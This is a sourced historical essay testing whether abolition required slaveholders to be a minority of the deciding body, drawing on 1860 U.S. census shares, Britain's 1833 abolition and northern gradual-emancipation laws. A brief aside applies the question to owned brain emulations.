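# Did abolition require that slaveholders be a minority of those who decided?

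## What exactly is the claim, and what would refute it?

Slavery was lawful in every European colony in the Americas in 1775 and nowhere in the Americas by the end of 1888. Britain's Parliament voted to end it in the colonies, and the northern United States ended it mostly by vote. The American South kept it until it lost a war. Brazil's parliament abolished it in 1888, later than any other country in the Americas. Historians have explained these differences in how slavery ended by religion, economics and slave revolts. A simpler explanation is who was voting. Slaveholders governed the South and Brazil, but they were few in Britain and the northern states, and most of Britain's slaves lived an ocean away from the voters.

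The claim is that a polity abolishes slavery by its own legal decision only if slaveholders are a minority of those who decide.

"Those who decide", or the deciding polity, are the people or bodies whose consent was legally enough to end slavery in a place, such as an electorate, a legislature or a monarch. They need not have lived there. For Jamaica, the deciding polity was Parliament in London, in the metropole (the ruling country of an empire). The planters' assembly in Jamaica could protest abolition but not prevent it. "By its own legal decision" excludes Haiti, where slaves freed themselves by revolution, and places where a conquering army freed them.

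### Number, power and stake

People who make this claim can mean three different things by it, and a case that sinks one can leave the others standing.

People who make this claim may mean that slaveholders must be few. This number version is measured by the slaveholder share, the fraction of a stated group (such as persons, households, voters or legislators) that holds slaves. If a majority vote decides whether to abolish slavery, the natural threshold is half of the voters.

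The claim may instead mean that slaveholders must not control the deciding body (the power version). A group can be a small share of the population and still hold most of the seats or a decisive veto. Apportionment, the rule that assigns seats in a legislature or convention to districts, can by itself give slaveholders control if it gives their districts more seats than the number of voters there would justify.

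In the stake version, abolition requires that the deciders have small stakes in slavery. A person's stake is the money that person would lose if the bound workers went free. Someone who owns nobody usually has a small stake, so this version usually agrees with the other two. It differs from them when the law itself reduces the loss. A legislature full of slaveholders might accept abolition if the treasury paid them full price. It might also accept gradual emancipation, a law that frees people born after a set date, usually after years of service, and keeps those already in slavery enslaved. The stake version can also differ from the others when someone owns no slaves but would lose a great deal, as a banker with mortgages on plantations might.

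A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. The claim is about necessity, so only an abolition where slaveholders were not a minority of those who decided would count against it. The South is consistent with the claim, because slaveholders ruled there and slavery survived.

An electorate in which most voters owned slaves and freed them anyway would refute the number version. It is hard to think of one. Slaves were expensive, and even in Mississippi, the state with the highest share, slightly under half of families owned any. So the number version may look well supported mainly because history offers almost no cases that could refute it, and the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence for it.

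The power version is easier to test. It would be refuted if a legislature with a slaveholding majority, or a monarch who depended on slaveholders, ended slavery without being under military threat. Brazil's parliament is the obvious candidate. The stake version would be refuted if deciders voted away a large part of their own wealth without compensation.

If abolition passes, a defender of the power version can always say that slaveholders must have lost control by then, and a defender of the stake version can say that slaves must have become nearly worthless. These explanations will sometimes be true, but they have to rest on something measured before the vote, such as the slaveholder share of legislators, who held the veto, or the market price of slaves. Otherwise, no case could count against either version.

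Some people hold the stronger view that a slaveholding minority is sufficient for abolition. If "minority" refers only to numbers, this is false. Slaveholders were a minority of southern voters, yet the South did not abolish slavery until the Civil War. Almost none of the electors of Britain's Parliament owned a slave, yet Parliament let colonial slavery run for well over a century. People with little to lose from abolition may still not want it. Abolition also needs a constituency for freedom, meaning people with a vote or other power who would use it to free bound workers.

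The best-known abolitions, the British and the northern ones, are weak evidence for choosing between the versions of the claim. On the usual account, three conditions held at once: slaveholders were few, they did not control the legislature, and they were the only people with a say who had much to lose. Cases where only some of these conditions held are more informative.

### A minority of whom?

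The slaveholder share depends on which group is counted, and the South in 1860 is the standard example of how much it can vary. Internet memes claim that only 1.4% of Americans owned slaves. Snopes' *Did Only 1.4 Percent of White Americans Own Slaves in 1860?* (2019) traced that figure to dividing 393,975 slaveholders by 27,233,198 free people. The arithmetic is correct, but the denominator includes the entire free population of the North, where slavery was illegal, and every free infant in the country.

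Excluding the North helps only a little. *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* puts the number of owners at 385,000, and Hacker, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *IPUMS Full Count Datasets of Slaves and Slaveholders in the United States*, give the census total as 395,216. The slave states had about eight million white inhabitants, so owners were just under 5% of them by either count.

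The big jump in the slaveholding share comes from counting families instead of individuals. According to *1860 Census Population*, Alabama had 33,730 slaveholders among 529,121 free people, or 6.4%. Those free people lived in 96,603 families, and dividing the number of slaveholders by the number of families gives 35%. The second figure is higher because the average free family had between five and six members and the census usually listed only one of them as the holder.

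| Group counted, 1860 | Slaveholder share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Free people, whole United States | 1.4% | Snopes |
| Families, whole United States | 7.4% | Snopes |
| White people, slave states | just under 5% | total from Hacker and colleagues |
| Families, four border states that did not secede | 15.9% | *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* |
| Families, all fifteen slave states | 26% | *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* |
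| Families, eleven Confederate states | 30.8% | *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* |
| Families, seven states that seceded first | 36.7% | *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* |
| White southern men aged 50 to 74 | 31.8% | Hacker and colleagues |

The family figures are estimates. They treat the number of slaveholders as roughly equal to the number of slaveholding households because, according to the Civil War blog Dead Confederates (2011), the great majority of those households had a single listed holder, the head. Households with two holders would make the estimate too high. *An Analysis of Slaveholders According to the 1850 Census* (Chiswick and Robinson, 2025) provides a better check for 1850, using a one-in-a-hundred sample that links slaves to the free people who held them. In that sample, 4.7% of free southerners were slaveholders and 26.6% lived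 in a household with one, so the gap between the individual and family figures is not just a result of how the family figures were estimated.

"Holder" is also a looser word than "owner". Census-takers in 1850 were instructed to record whoever had the slave at work, which could mean someone hiring the slave from the owner. Chiswick and Robinson cite an estimate that about 7.5% of the slave workforce was out on hire at any moment, so the discrepancy is modest.

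The right denominator depends on which version of the claim is being tested. The number version is about voters, who in the South of 1860 were adult white men. They made up a little under a quarter of the white population, and Chiswick and Robinson found that about nine in ten slaveholders were male, which puts the slaveholder share of the electorate at very roughly a fifth. The share rose steeply with age. Hacker and colleagues found that under 1% of white southern males aged 15 to 19 held slaves, compared with 20.2% of men aged 40 to 44 and nearly a third of those over 50. A count taken in a single year therefore misses many younger men who could expect to own slaves one day. For the stake version, the household is the better unit, because a wife or a son would feel the loss as much as the man named in the census. For the power version, the relevant figure is the share of legislators who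 held slaves.

Slaveholders were a minority in every southern state, even Mississippi, whether counted as persons or as families. The count by family also includes slaveholders' relatives, who had a close reason to side with them.

### Would more owners make abolition harder or easier?

Two well-known arguments in political economy give opposite answers.

The economist Duncan Black published the median-voter argument in 1948. If voters' views on a question fit along a single line and each voter prefers the option nearest their own position, the option the middle voter likes best beats any rival in a straight majority vote, because that voter plus everyone on one side makes a majority. For slavery, the line runs from voters who would lose nothing from abolition to those who would lose most, assuming everyone votes in their own financial interest. If owners are 40% of voters, the middle voter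 owns nobody, and abolition can pass if non-owners prefer it even mildly. If owners are 60%, the middle voter is an owner and abolition fails. The result depends on whether owners are more than half of voters, not on how much each owner would lose, because each has one vote regardless of the loss.

The American economist Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a group wins something, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help. If a result is worth V in total to a group of n equal members, each gets V/n, and a member has reason to bear the whole cost c alone only if V/n is greater than c. Suppose 100 owners would each lose £10,000 if a bill passed, and a million other people would each gain £1, so that each side has £1 million at stake. If lobbying to defeat the bill costs £5,000, any one owner would gain by paying for it alone. Nobody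 on the other side would spend £5,000 to gain £1, and each can hope that someone else will, so the owners win despite being outnumbered.

Slaveholders had the kind of stakes Olson had in mind. Chiswick and Robinson quote an estimate of $3.1 to $3.6 billion for the market value of the South's slaves on the eve of the war, or about $8,000 to $9,000 for each of some 395,000 holders. By comparison, *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* gives the region's average wealth per head as $3,978. Many owners held much less than the average slaveholder, since nearly half had fewer than five slaves, and 395,000 people is not a small group by Olson's standards. Olson's argument best fits the planters with twenty or more slaves, who were about one owner in eight.

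If slave ownership spreads more widely while the total value of the slaves stays fixed, the median-voter argument implies that abolition becomes less likely, and impossible once owners are a majority of those who decide. Olson's argument implies that abolition becomes more likely, because each owner has less to defend and less reason to fund its defence. The two arguments are logically compatible, since Black's result is about counting votes and Olson's is about what happens beforehand, in lobbying, funding and the choice of what comes to a vote. Which of them matters more is an empirical question.

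Neither argument explains much about where the demand for abolition comes from. Members of an antislavery society made no money if it succeeded, so by Olson's reasoning the society should barely have existed. Olson conceded that his theory offered little insight into philanthropic and religious lobbies.

### Emulations

An emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only matches the original's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the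 memory or report that it was missing.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and nobody is close. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a wiring map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reported that the largest piece mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. When enthusiasts connected the fly map to video games, the neuroscientist Mineault explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly, because the map records how many connections run between two neurons but not their exact strength and delay. The Allen Institute's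 *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) gives estimates of three to eight years for a full fruit fly or zebrafish emulation and a few decades for a human one.

Slavery is relevant to a technology this young because an emulation would be a worker somebody could own. The history of abolition is evidence about how people behave when the law requires them to give up workers they profit from, though not about whether an emulation would be conscious. If emulations, like slaves, had no vote, everyone who decided would be human. Under broad ownership, where most of the public owns emulations through shares, pension funds or a public fund, most of those humans would be owners.

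Slavery almost never produced that situation, and the versions of the claim disagree about it. The number version implies that a public of owners would not free its emulations. The stake version implies that it might, if each person's holding were small enough. Olson's argument also suggests that it might, since small holders make poor lobbyists. On the power version, the answer depends on who actually controls the decision, which could be the public or whoever manages the funds in its name.

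## How did slave-owners lose the vote in Britain?

Parliament ended slavery in the Caribbean colonies with the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, which took effect on 1 August 1834. Parliament consisted of the king, the House of Lords and an elected House of Commons with 658 members, and the colonies elected none of them. Neither planters nor slaves living in Jamaica had a vote on the question, so slaveholders could affect the outcome only through owners and allies in Britain.

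### Who owned slaves from Britain?

When slavery ended, the government compensated the owners, and its records of who applied are the closest thing to a census of them. It received about 46,000 claims, many from absentees in Britain. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, puts the number of owners at more than 25,000, which is lower than the number of claims because one person could make several.

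Even if every compensation claim had come from a different voter, slaveholders would have made up less than 6% of the roughly 800,000 men who could vote in the United Kingdom after 1832. The real share was much lower, since many owners lived in the colonies and others were women. Britain therefore fits the claim that abolition required slaveholders to be a numerical minority of those who decided, but they had been one for over a century, so numbers alone cannot explain why abolition happened when it did.

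People in Britain could own slaves without being rich or knowing the Caribbean. Leon-Ablan, who relies heavily on the historian Nicholas Draper's study of the compensation records, describes a very mixed group of owners. Some were large planters who had become prominent in British society. Many owned only a handful of slaves and no land, hired the slaves out to plantations, and were several steps removed from the original buyers. London merchants and bankers became owners when a plantation defaulted on a loan. Draper also found people who had acquired two or three slaves during a tour of duty in the West Indies.

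Some of the country gentry owned slaves too. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, looked up the MPs elected in 1832 in a database of British slave-owners and found 15% of the gentry MPs and 30% of the merchant MPs listed.

Still more people owned no slaves but had money at stake as creditors. The historian Keiko Kawawake (川分 2011) argues in *奴隷貿易廃止期のイギリス議会と西インド利害関係者* that earlier historians overlooked them. Merchant houses in London and Bristol sold the planters' sugar, bought their supplies and lent them money, often against the estate. Some of the money the houses lent came from well-off families, widows, unmarried women and children with inheritances, who had invested it with them. An annuitant, someone entitled to a fixed yearly payment, might therefore live off a Jamaican plantation without owning any slaves.

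The planters knew that these people could be useful. In April 1789, with the Commons about to debate the slave trade, a notice in the government's gazette called mortgagees, annuitants and other creditors to a London meeting with the planters and merchants. The meeting drew 283 people. Bryan Edwards, an MP who owned several Jamaican plantations, argued in the Commons in 1797 that widows and orphans depended on West Indian property.

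Having money in the West Indies did not reliably make people defend slavery, however. Kawawake identified 122 MPs with West India interests who sat between 1788 and 1807, the years when Parliament debated the slave trade. Some fought abolition hard, many took no recorded action, and a few supported it. Alexander Baring, of the banking family, regularly attended the West India merchants' meetings but consistently supported ending the trade. Joseph Foster-Barham, a Jamaica planter, first wanted delay and later supported abolition with compensation. The most active opponents were the colonial agents, whom the colonies' assemblies paid to lobby in London. Positions on the slave trade are only a rough guide to positions on slavery in 1833, because a planter who already had enough slaves could do without the trade in new ones much more easily than without slavery itself.

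### How many sat in Parliament?

Contemporaries called the alliance of Caribbean merchants and planters in Britain the West India interest, and most historians, including Mullen (2023) in *Proslavery Collaborations Between British Outport and Metropole*, still use the term. Its size in the Commons depends on who counts as a member. The historian B. W. Higman worked mainly from an older list of planters and merchants. Kawawake added people who attended meetings of the West India Committee, the main London lobby, and people whose biographies mention West Indian property or relatives. Draper counted MPs who appear in the compensation records, which include many creditors.

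| Parliament | Higman | Kawawake | Draper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–26 | 39 | 55 | 65 |
| 1826–30 | 40 | 54 | 60 |
| 1830–31 | 36 | 46 | 53 |
| 1831–32 | 31 | 42 | 50 |

Draper's highest figure is about 10% of the Commons and Higman's is about 6%. All three series fall by a fifth to a quarter. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because the last two Parliaments were short and left less time for by-elections to bring in new names.

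By any of these counts, slaveholders and their creditors were a small minority of both the legislature and the electorate. If the power version of the claim required only that slaveholders not hold most of the seats, Britain would have met that requirement throughout.

### How did a tenth of the Commons hold off abolition?

Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, proposed gradual abolition in May 1823 but made no progress for seven years. Taylor (2020), in *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*, attributes this largely to ministers' support for the planters. George Canning, the foreign secretary and leader of the Commons, answered Buxton with resolutions that promised improvement but required nothing. The home secretary, the president of the Board of Trade and the junior minister for the colonies also sided with the planters. William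 Holmes, the government's chief whip, was responsible for getting MPs to vote with the ministry and was also the leading agent for the slave colony of Demerara.

In 1824 the government issued an order to improve the treatment of slaves in Trinidad. According to Taylor, the planters had drafted the order's measures themselves and knew the measures would not reduce output.

As Olson's argument about small groups with large stakes would predict, the interest was also well organised, with associations in London, Bristol, Liverpool and Glasgow. According to Mullen, the editor of a sympathetic newspaper was the chief propagandist for the Glasgow association, founded in 1807. Mullen argues that lobbying helped delay emancipation long enough for some members to build fortunes that were large by national standards.

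Historians disagree about when this influence began to fade. Mullen cites Angelina Osborne, who sees the London committee's acceptance in 1823 of milder treatment for slaves as an admission of weakness. Taylor thinks the West Indians were still among the leading interest groups in Britain in the 1830s. These views are easier to reconcile than they look, because a lobby that can turn a demand for abolition into a promise of better treatment is still getting most of what it wants.

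Slaveholders in the 1820s had the goodwill of the people who decided what came to a vote in Parliament, most of whom owned no slaves, but they did not control Parliament themselves. A minority that cares a great deal can get its way when most legislators do not much care. It is also unclear whether slaveholders were holding back a majority for abolition. William Wilberforce, the veteran abolitionist, thought that the Commons of 1823 contained only a few firm abolitionists, and the movement itself asked for gradual measures until 1830.

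### What changed between 1830 and 1833?

Slave-owners first lost their allies in government. The Tories split in 1829 over admitting Catholics to Parliament, and the Whigs took office late in 1830. The Whigs were friendlier to emancipation but put parliamentary reform first. In 1831 impatient abolitionists led by George Stephen founded the Agency Committee to campaign for immediate emancipation.

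That Christmas, about 60,000 slaves in Jamaica revolted. Taylor writes that ministers began to fear losing the Caribbean to civil war unless they freed the slaves. So the votes of 1833 do not show a distant majority acting without pressure, although the revolt threatened the colonies and not Parliament.

The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished many "rotten boroughs", small constituencies that a wealthy patron could control. It also gave seats in the Commons to growing industrial towns and widened the franchise. Taylor reports that the West India interest lost dozens of allies along with the rotten boroughs, and calls the House that met in 1833 the first with a majority for abolition.

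Counts of MPs suggest that the slaveholder share of the Commons barely moved after reform, and that the change was among the other nine-tenths of members. On a narrow count, the new House had thirty MPs with a financial interest in the sugar colonies and five more who supported the planters without one, which is close to Higman's 31 for the previous House. On a broader definition, Figueroa and Fouka found 51 MPs with links to slavery among the 550 they studied, or 9%, while Draper found 50 in the previous House, just under 8% of its seats. The definitions differ too much for the small rise to be meaningful.

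Pledges were part of that change. Before the election of December 1832, the abolitionists asked candidates to pledge to vote for emancipation, and published the names of those who agreed. Taylor says hundreds did. A pledge suits a cause that many voters favour mildly, because they can act on it while giving up almost nothing.

Leon-Ablan compared published pledges with later votes for 320 MPs from English and Welsh boroughs. Of the 77 who had pledged, 46 (60%) sided with the abolitionists in at least one recorded vote in 1833, compared with 64 (26%) of the 243 who had not. This difference may be because convinced abolitionists were more willing to pledge. More than half of the MPs who sided with the abolitionists had not pledged. The figures also understate support, since they don't distinguish MPs who were absent from those who disagreed.

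The abolition bill passed its second reading on 22 July 1833 without opposition. The Marquess of Chandos, who had chaired the West India lobby, had declared himself an abolitionist earlier that year. He later claimed compensation for 379 slaves in Jamaica.

The compensation helps explain why resistance ended so quietly. By 1823 the abolitionists had accepted that owners would have to be paid, because Parliament customarily paid when it interfered with private property, and in 1825 they estimated the cost at about £33 million. The government eventually negotiated a grant of £20 million with the West India lobby. This was roughly 5% of a year's national output and about £25 for each of the 800,000 people freed, who received nothing. The owners also got "apprenticeship", further compulsory labour that lasted until 1838. Anson and Bennett (2022), in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43*,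 call the money part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. Parliament did not legally need the owners' consent, but the bill had to pass the House of Lords, where slaveholding peers had recently set up a committee to defend slavery, and colonial officials had to carry it out. The offer was also a good one for many owners, because few people in Britain wanted to buy Caribbean property by then. Leon-Ablan describes the payment as effectively a bailout. Anson and Bennett traced £3.4 million that the government paid in its own stock, and found that the recipients and their agents had sold almost all of it by 1844.

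### Who voted against the owners in 1833?

There was no roll-call vote on abolition itself because nobody opposed the second reading. The surviving votes are on its terms, chiefly how much to pay the owners and how long apprenticeship should last. The abolitionists lost these votes, and the official reports named only the losing side. In the two statistical studies that use these lists, an MP who "voted for abolition" is one who wanted a worse deal for the owners than the government was offering.

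Figueroa and Fouka studied 546 MPs, about 38% of whom had joined the abolitionist side at least once. Only 25 of the MPs had manufacturing interests. They were 36 percentage points more likely than the rest to have joined, and 27 points more likely after allowing for party, religion, education, slave ownership and the character of the constituency. MPs with personal links to slavery were about 20 points less likely to have joined, and only one of the manufacturers had such a link.

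This supports the stake version fairly directly, since those with most to lose resisted abolition and a group with almost nothing to lose supported it. However, Figueroa and Fouka argue that money was only part of the explanation. In Parliament, manufacturers' speeches used more words about harm and fairness, and fewer about loyalty and authority, than other MPs' speeches did, even in debates unrelated to slavery. Aristocratic MPs showed the opposite pattern, and seem to have been less supportive of abolition although only 7% or 8% of them had links to slavery (the difference in votes is not statistically significant).

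Figueroa and Fouka also note that merchants, who had the most links to slavery, voted no differently from others, and they take this as evidence that money was not the only influence on votes. I find this less persuasive than the speeches, because the regression already holds slave ownership constant.

 

The Commons also had only half as many manufacturers as MPs with links to slavery, so the manufacturers' own votes could not have decided much. Manufacturers had more influence outside Parliament. Figueroa and Fouka collected 12,124 antislavery petitions sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833 and mapped them to parishes in England and Wales. As industry grew, the number of petitions rose about 19% more in parishes that lay wholly over coal than in those with none. By 1833 about a fifth of British men over 15 had signed one, including many who could not vote. These petitioners were the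 constituency for freedom that Parliament had lacked in the 1820s, and they were largely people who would lose little from abolition.

Leon-Ablan looked instead at slave-owners among the constituents of 192 boroughs in England and Wales. For each borough, Leon-Ablan counted the residents who owned slaves in colonies that had a large revolt between 1823 and 1832, and checked whether at least one of the borough's MPs took the abolitionist side in any of seven votes in June and July 1833. Boroughs with more of these owners were more likely to have such an MP. Leon-Ablan estimates that the revolts account for between 37 and 43 votes, and proposes that the revolts made slaves a worse investment, so owners became keener to give them up for compensation and pressed their MPs to support abolition.

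Some of the checks support this. Slaveholding in Jamaica and Guiana, which had large revolts in those years, predicts abolitionist votes, while slaveholding in Barbados, Antigua and St Vincent, which did not, has no statistically clear effect. Within Jamaica, owning slaves in the four parishes where the 1831 revolt took place also predicts abolitionist votes. Jamaican slave prices fell after a smaller revolt in 1823–24, but the price series ends before the 1831 revolt.

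There are reasons for caution, though. Only 89 of the 192 boroughs had an MP who voted with the abolitionists, so the estimate attributes nearly half of them to revolts, and its margin of error runs from about 5 votes to about 80. The estimate for St Vincent is larger than the one for Jamaica, just less precise. A bigger problem is that an owner who wanted to be bought out would have wanted generous compensation and a long apprenticeship, while the MPs whom Leon-Ablan counts as abolitionist voted for less of both. Owners may have pushed their MPs towards abolition in general and then failed to control how they voted on the details, but the study cannot show that.

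If Leon-Ablan is right, having more slaveholders among the voters made abolition more likely in these boroughs, the reverse of what a simple reading of the number version suggests. The result does not refute that version, because owners were far from a majority in every borough. It fits the stake version, in which owners give way once their slaves are worth less to them than the money on offer. It is also consistent with Figueroa and Fouka's finding that slave-owning MPs resisted, since that finding concerns the MPs' own slaveholding rather than their constituents'.

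### What did the planters' own assemblies do?

The people whom Parliament freed also lived under legislatures that planters ran. Jamaica, Barbados and most of the older sugar islands had elected assemblies that made local law, and Parliament gave them several chances to act. In 1797 Charles Rose Ellis, an MP from a Jamaican planter family, moved that the assemblies should improve the slaves' condition until the slave population grew without imports from Africa. The Commons agreed by 99 votes to 63, but Kawawake notes that the motion had little effect. In the 1820s the British government tried again with rules requiring milder treatment of slaves, but Leon-Ablan reports that the colonial administrations responsible for enforcing them largely ignored them.

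No assembly in the sugar colonies voted to end slavery before Parliament did, and none could stop Parliament from ending it. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article on enslaved people's legal politics, describes the 1833 Act as confirming that the king in Parliament was sovereign over everyone in the British dominions, including slaves.

This is about as close to a controlled comparison as historical cases get. The slaves, crops and decade were the same, but the legislature full of owners kept slavery while the one with few owners ended it. However, the comparison cannot distinguish between the three versions of the claim, and neither can the British and northern abolitions themselves.

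Another advantage of having a distant Parliament decide was that it could compensate the planters with money from British taxpayers, most of whom owned no slaves. An assembly of planters offering the same compensation would have had to raise much of the money from the planters themselves.

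## Were slaveholders really a distant minority in the northern United States?

Slaveholders were distant from the people deciding in only one of the North's two decisions to end slavery. Between 1780 and 1804, five northern states passed gradual emancipation laws for their own slaves, whose owners were voters and neighbours of the people deciding. In 1864 and 1865, northern majorities in Congress approved the Thirteenth Amendment to the Constitution, which ended slavery in the South. Only this second decision fits the comparison often made between the North and Britain, as places where voters who owned no slaves freed other people's.

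### How common were northern slaveholders?

New York had 21,193 slaves in 1790 and New Jersey had 11,423, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860*. Slaves made up 6.2% of the population in each state. Landy (2017), in *When Men Amongst Us, Shall Cease to Be*, puts slaveholders at about 14% of New York families, only slightly less than in Kentucky. If slaveholders in New Jersey owned about as many slaves each as those in New York, they made up about the same share of families.

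Pennsylvania had far fewer. Its 3,707 slaves in 1790 were 0.8% of the population, so even if each had belonged to a different family, only about 5% of families would have held slaves. That count came ten years after the state's emancipation law, but the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery* puts slaves at 5% of the population at their peak in 1750.

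Some counties looked much more like the South. In Kings County, New York, now Brooklyn, 30% of the people were slaves in 1790. About 60% of white families there held slaves, and 74% did in the town of Flatbush, according to In Pursuit of Freedom's *Gradual Emancipation*. No southern state had as high a share of slaveholding families in 1860. In New Jersey, slavery grew in some counties and shrank in others. Gigantino (2010), in *Freedom and Unfreedom in the "Garden of America"*, reports that between 1790 and 1800 the number of slaves rose by 22% to 2,825 in Bergen County, near New York City. It fell by 68% to 61 in Gloucester County, in the south-west, where many people were Quakers (a Protestant group that had turned against slavery).

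So slaveholders were a minority in every northern state, but not a distant one, and in Kings County most white families held slaves. The state legislature, however, decided on abolition for every county, including Kings.

### Did more slaveholders mean a later or weaker law?

| State | Enslaved share of population, 1790 | Slaveholder share of families, 1790 | First law | Age at which children went free | Slaves in 1830 |
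|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0.8% | at most about 5% | 1780 | 28 | 403 |
| New York | 6.2% | about 14% | 1799 | 28 (men), 25 (women) | 75 |
| New Jersey | 6.2% | probably near 14% | 1804 | 25 (men), 21 (women) | 2,254 |

The dates fit the idea that slaveholders delayed abolition. Connecticut and Rhode Island, where fewer than 2% of people were slaves in 1790, passed abolition laws in 1784, soon after Pennsylvania. New York took another 15 years, and New Jersey took another 20.

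New York's legislature considered gradual emancipation in 1785, 1796, 1797 and 1798 before passing it in 1799. *The Gradual Emancipation Program, 1799 to 1848* (2007) identifies the main opponents as representatives of counties where Dutch families held many slaves. In January 1785 John Nicholson, an assemblyman from Ulster County, moved to postpone that year's bill to the next session. The motion failed, with ten members in favor, including both from Richmond County, three of Ulster's six and one of the two from Kings. The slaveholders' allies were not solely responsible for the bill's eventual failure. Both houses passed a version of it, but a council of the governor and senior judges vetoed it because it denied black men the vote, and the Assembly did not override the veto.

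In New Jersey the legislature removed abolition from a 1785 bill, and further bills failed in 1790, 1792 and 1794. Montclair State University attributes those later defeats to fierce opposition from members for slaveholding counties such as Bergen, Somerset and Monmouth. The state had also confiscated slaves from people loyal to Britain during the Revolutionary War and sold them to raise money. Gigantino quotes Governor William Livingston, who favoured abolition, asking how a state that had profited from such sales could justly make other owners free their slaves without compensation.

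The terms of the laws do not fit the pattern. Pennsylvania, with the fewest slaveholders, kept both sons and daughters of slaves in service until 28, and the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission calls its law the most conservative of the northern ones. New Jersey set the lowest ages of the three states. Its legislature started from 21 for men, considered 28 and settled on 25. It may be better to judge New Jersey by what happened to people already in slavery. New York eventually freed them and New Jersey never did, but the two states had about the same share of slaves.

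Pennsylvania had the closest vote, although it was not where slaveholders were most common. Its assembly passed the bill by 34 to 21, while New Jersey's bill passed with four votes against in the lower house and one in the upper. The most consistent opponents in Pennsylvania were Lutheran and Reformed members from heavily German counties, at least three-quarters of whom voted no. The Commission's explanation is that they probably feared for their social status once slaves were free, a fear that people who owned no slaves could also have.

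With only five laws to compare, other explanations for the delay are hard to rule out. Pennsylvania had a large Quaker population as well as few slaves, and the two were connected, because Quakers there had begun expelling members who would not free their slaves. But the split within New Jersey, where counties with more slaves resisted abolition and those with fewer pressed for it, suggests that ownership mattered.

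### Did slaveholders control New York's Senate?

In *Slavery and the New York State Legislature*, Benton matched state senators to records of slaveholding. Slaveholders held 17 of the 24 Senate seats in 1790 and 23 of 43 in 1800. The emancipation law passed in 1799, so slaveholders probably had a majority in the Senate, which could have blocked it.

The slaveholding majority in New York's senate is a serious problem for the power version of the claim, which requires that slaveholders not control the deciding body. It would refute that version outright if the 1799 law had freed the state's slaves, but the law freed nobody then in slavery. The majority was also thin by 1800, when slaveholders held 23 seats and 22 made a majority, and Benton's counts are for 1790 and 1800, not for the senators who voted in 1799. Counting owners treats a senator who owned a cook or a farmhand the same as a planter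 with a hundred slaves, though that senator did not necessarily see slaveholders as a political group he belonged to.

Apportionment had already weakened the older slaveholding counties. The Senate gained 19 seats between 1790 and 1800, but none went to the southern district, which included Kings, Richmond and New York City. That district's share of seats fell from 38% to 21%. The number of slaveholding senators rose, but their share of the chamber fell from 71% to 53%.

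### What did gradual emancipation cost an owner?

Under New York's law, everyone already enslaved remained a slave for life. A child born to an enslaved mother after 4 July 1799 was legally free, but had to serve the mother's owner until age 28 if male or 25 if female. According to the New York State Archives' *An Act for the gradual abolition of slavery*, the legislature modeled the law on Pennsylvania's and hoped these terms would appease owners.

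The loss to an owner was therefore the value of an adult's labour, postponed by a quarter of a century. If a slave would sell for P at age T and owners expect a yearly return of r, losing that slave at age T is equivalent to losing P/(1+r)^T at the child's birth. Goldin (1973), in *The Economics of Emancipation*, made this calculation with Maryland slave prices and a return of 10%. At that rate, losing a man worth $300 costs the owner about $21, valued at the man's birth, if he goes free at 28, and about $41 if he goes free at 21. Freeing the same man immediately, as an adult, costs the full $300. The expected loss was smaller still because many children died before reaching those ages. Owners of young women lost somewhat more, since the price of a woman had included the value of any children she might have.

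The owner also had to raise the child. Goldin cites the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, who found that enslaved girls began to bring in more than they cost at about age seven and a half, and boys at eight and a half. A legislature could in principle choose an age of freedom at which the later profits just covered the early expense. A lower age would give the owner a reason to abandon the infant, and a higher one would leave the owner with a profit. Goldin, crediting Engerman, suggests reading the New York and New Jersey laws this way, with the children's own labor covering the cost of their emancipation.

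New York also gave owners money, though it did not call it compensation. An owner could give up the right to a child's service within a year of the birth. Local officials then treated the child as a pauper and paid someone, often the same owner, $3.50 a month for its board. In New Utrecht, a town in Kings County, ten of the fourteen people who boarded such children were the owners who had abandoned them. One of these owners, William Denyse, collected $80.96 for keeping a boy named Adam from the age of one to four. *The Gradual Emancipation Program, 1799 to 1848* describes the scheme as disguised compensation, put into the law to win the cooperation of slaveholding interests.

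Owners responded to the money. In a sample of ten towns, they abandoned 46% of the children born in 1801. The legislature cut the payment to $2 in 1802 and stopped most of it at age four, and the figure for 1803 was 28%. In 1804 the legislature closed the scheme, withdrawing part of the concession it had made to get the law passed.

Some owners may have avoided the loss by smuggling slaves to the South, though nobody has a good count of how many were smuggled. Goldin estimates that about 19,000 of New York's slaves were freed, abandoned as children or smuggled out between 1800 and 1820. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the slave population would have grown by 20% a decade, even though no child born in the state after July 1799 was legally a slave.

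The low cost helps explain how abolition could pass in a state where thousands of voters owned slaves. Most voters owned none, so they could outvote the owners, and many owners had too little to lose to justify a long fight. Some owners even supported abolition while meaning to keep their own slaves for the time being. William Griffith, president of the New Jersey Abolition Society, owned slaves and argued that gradual abolition affected only future property. In New York's main antislavery group, the Manumission Society, Alexander Hamilton proposed requiring members to free their own slaves. The members voted this down, according to the NYC Municipal Archives' *The slow end of slavery in New York*, and continued to lobby for abolition.

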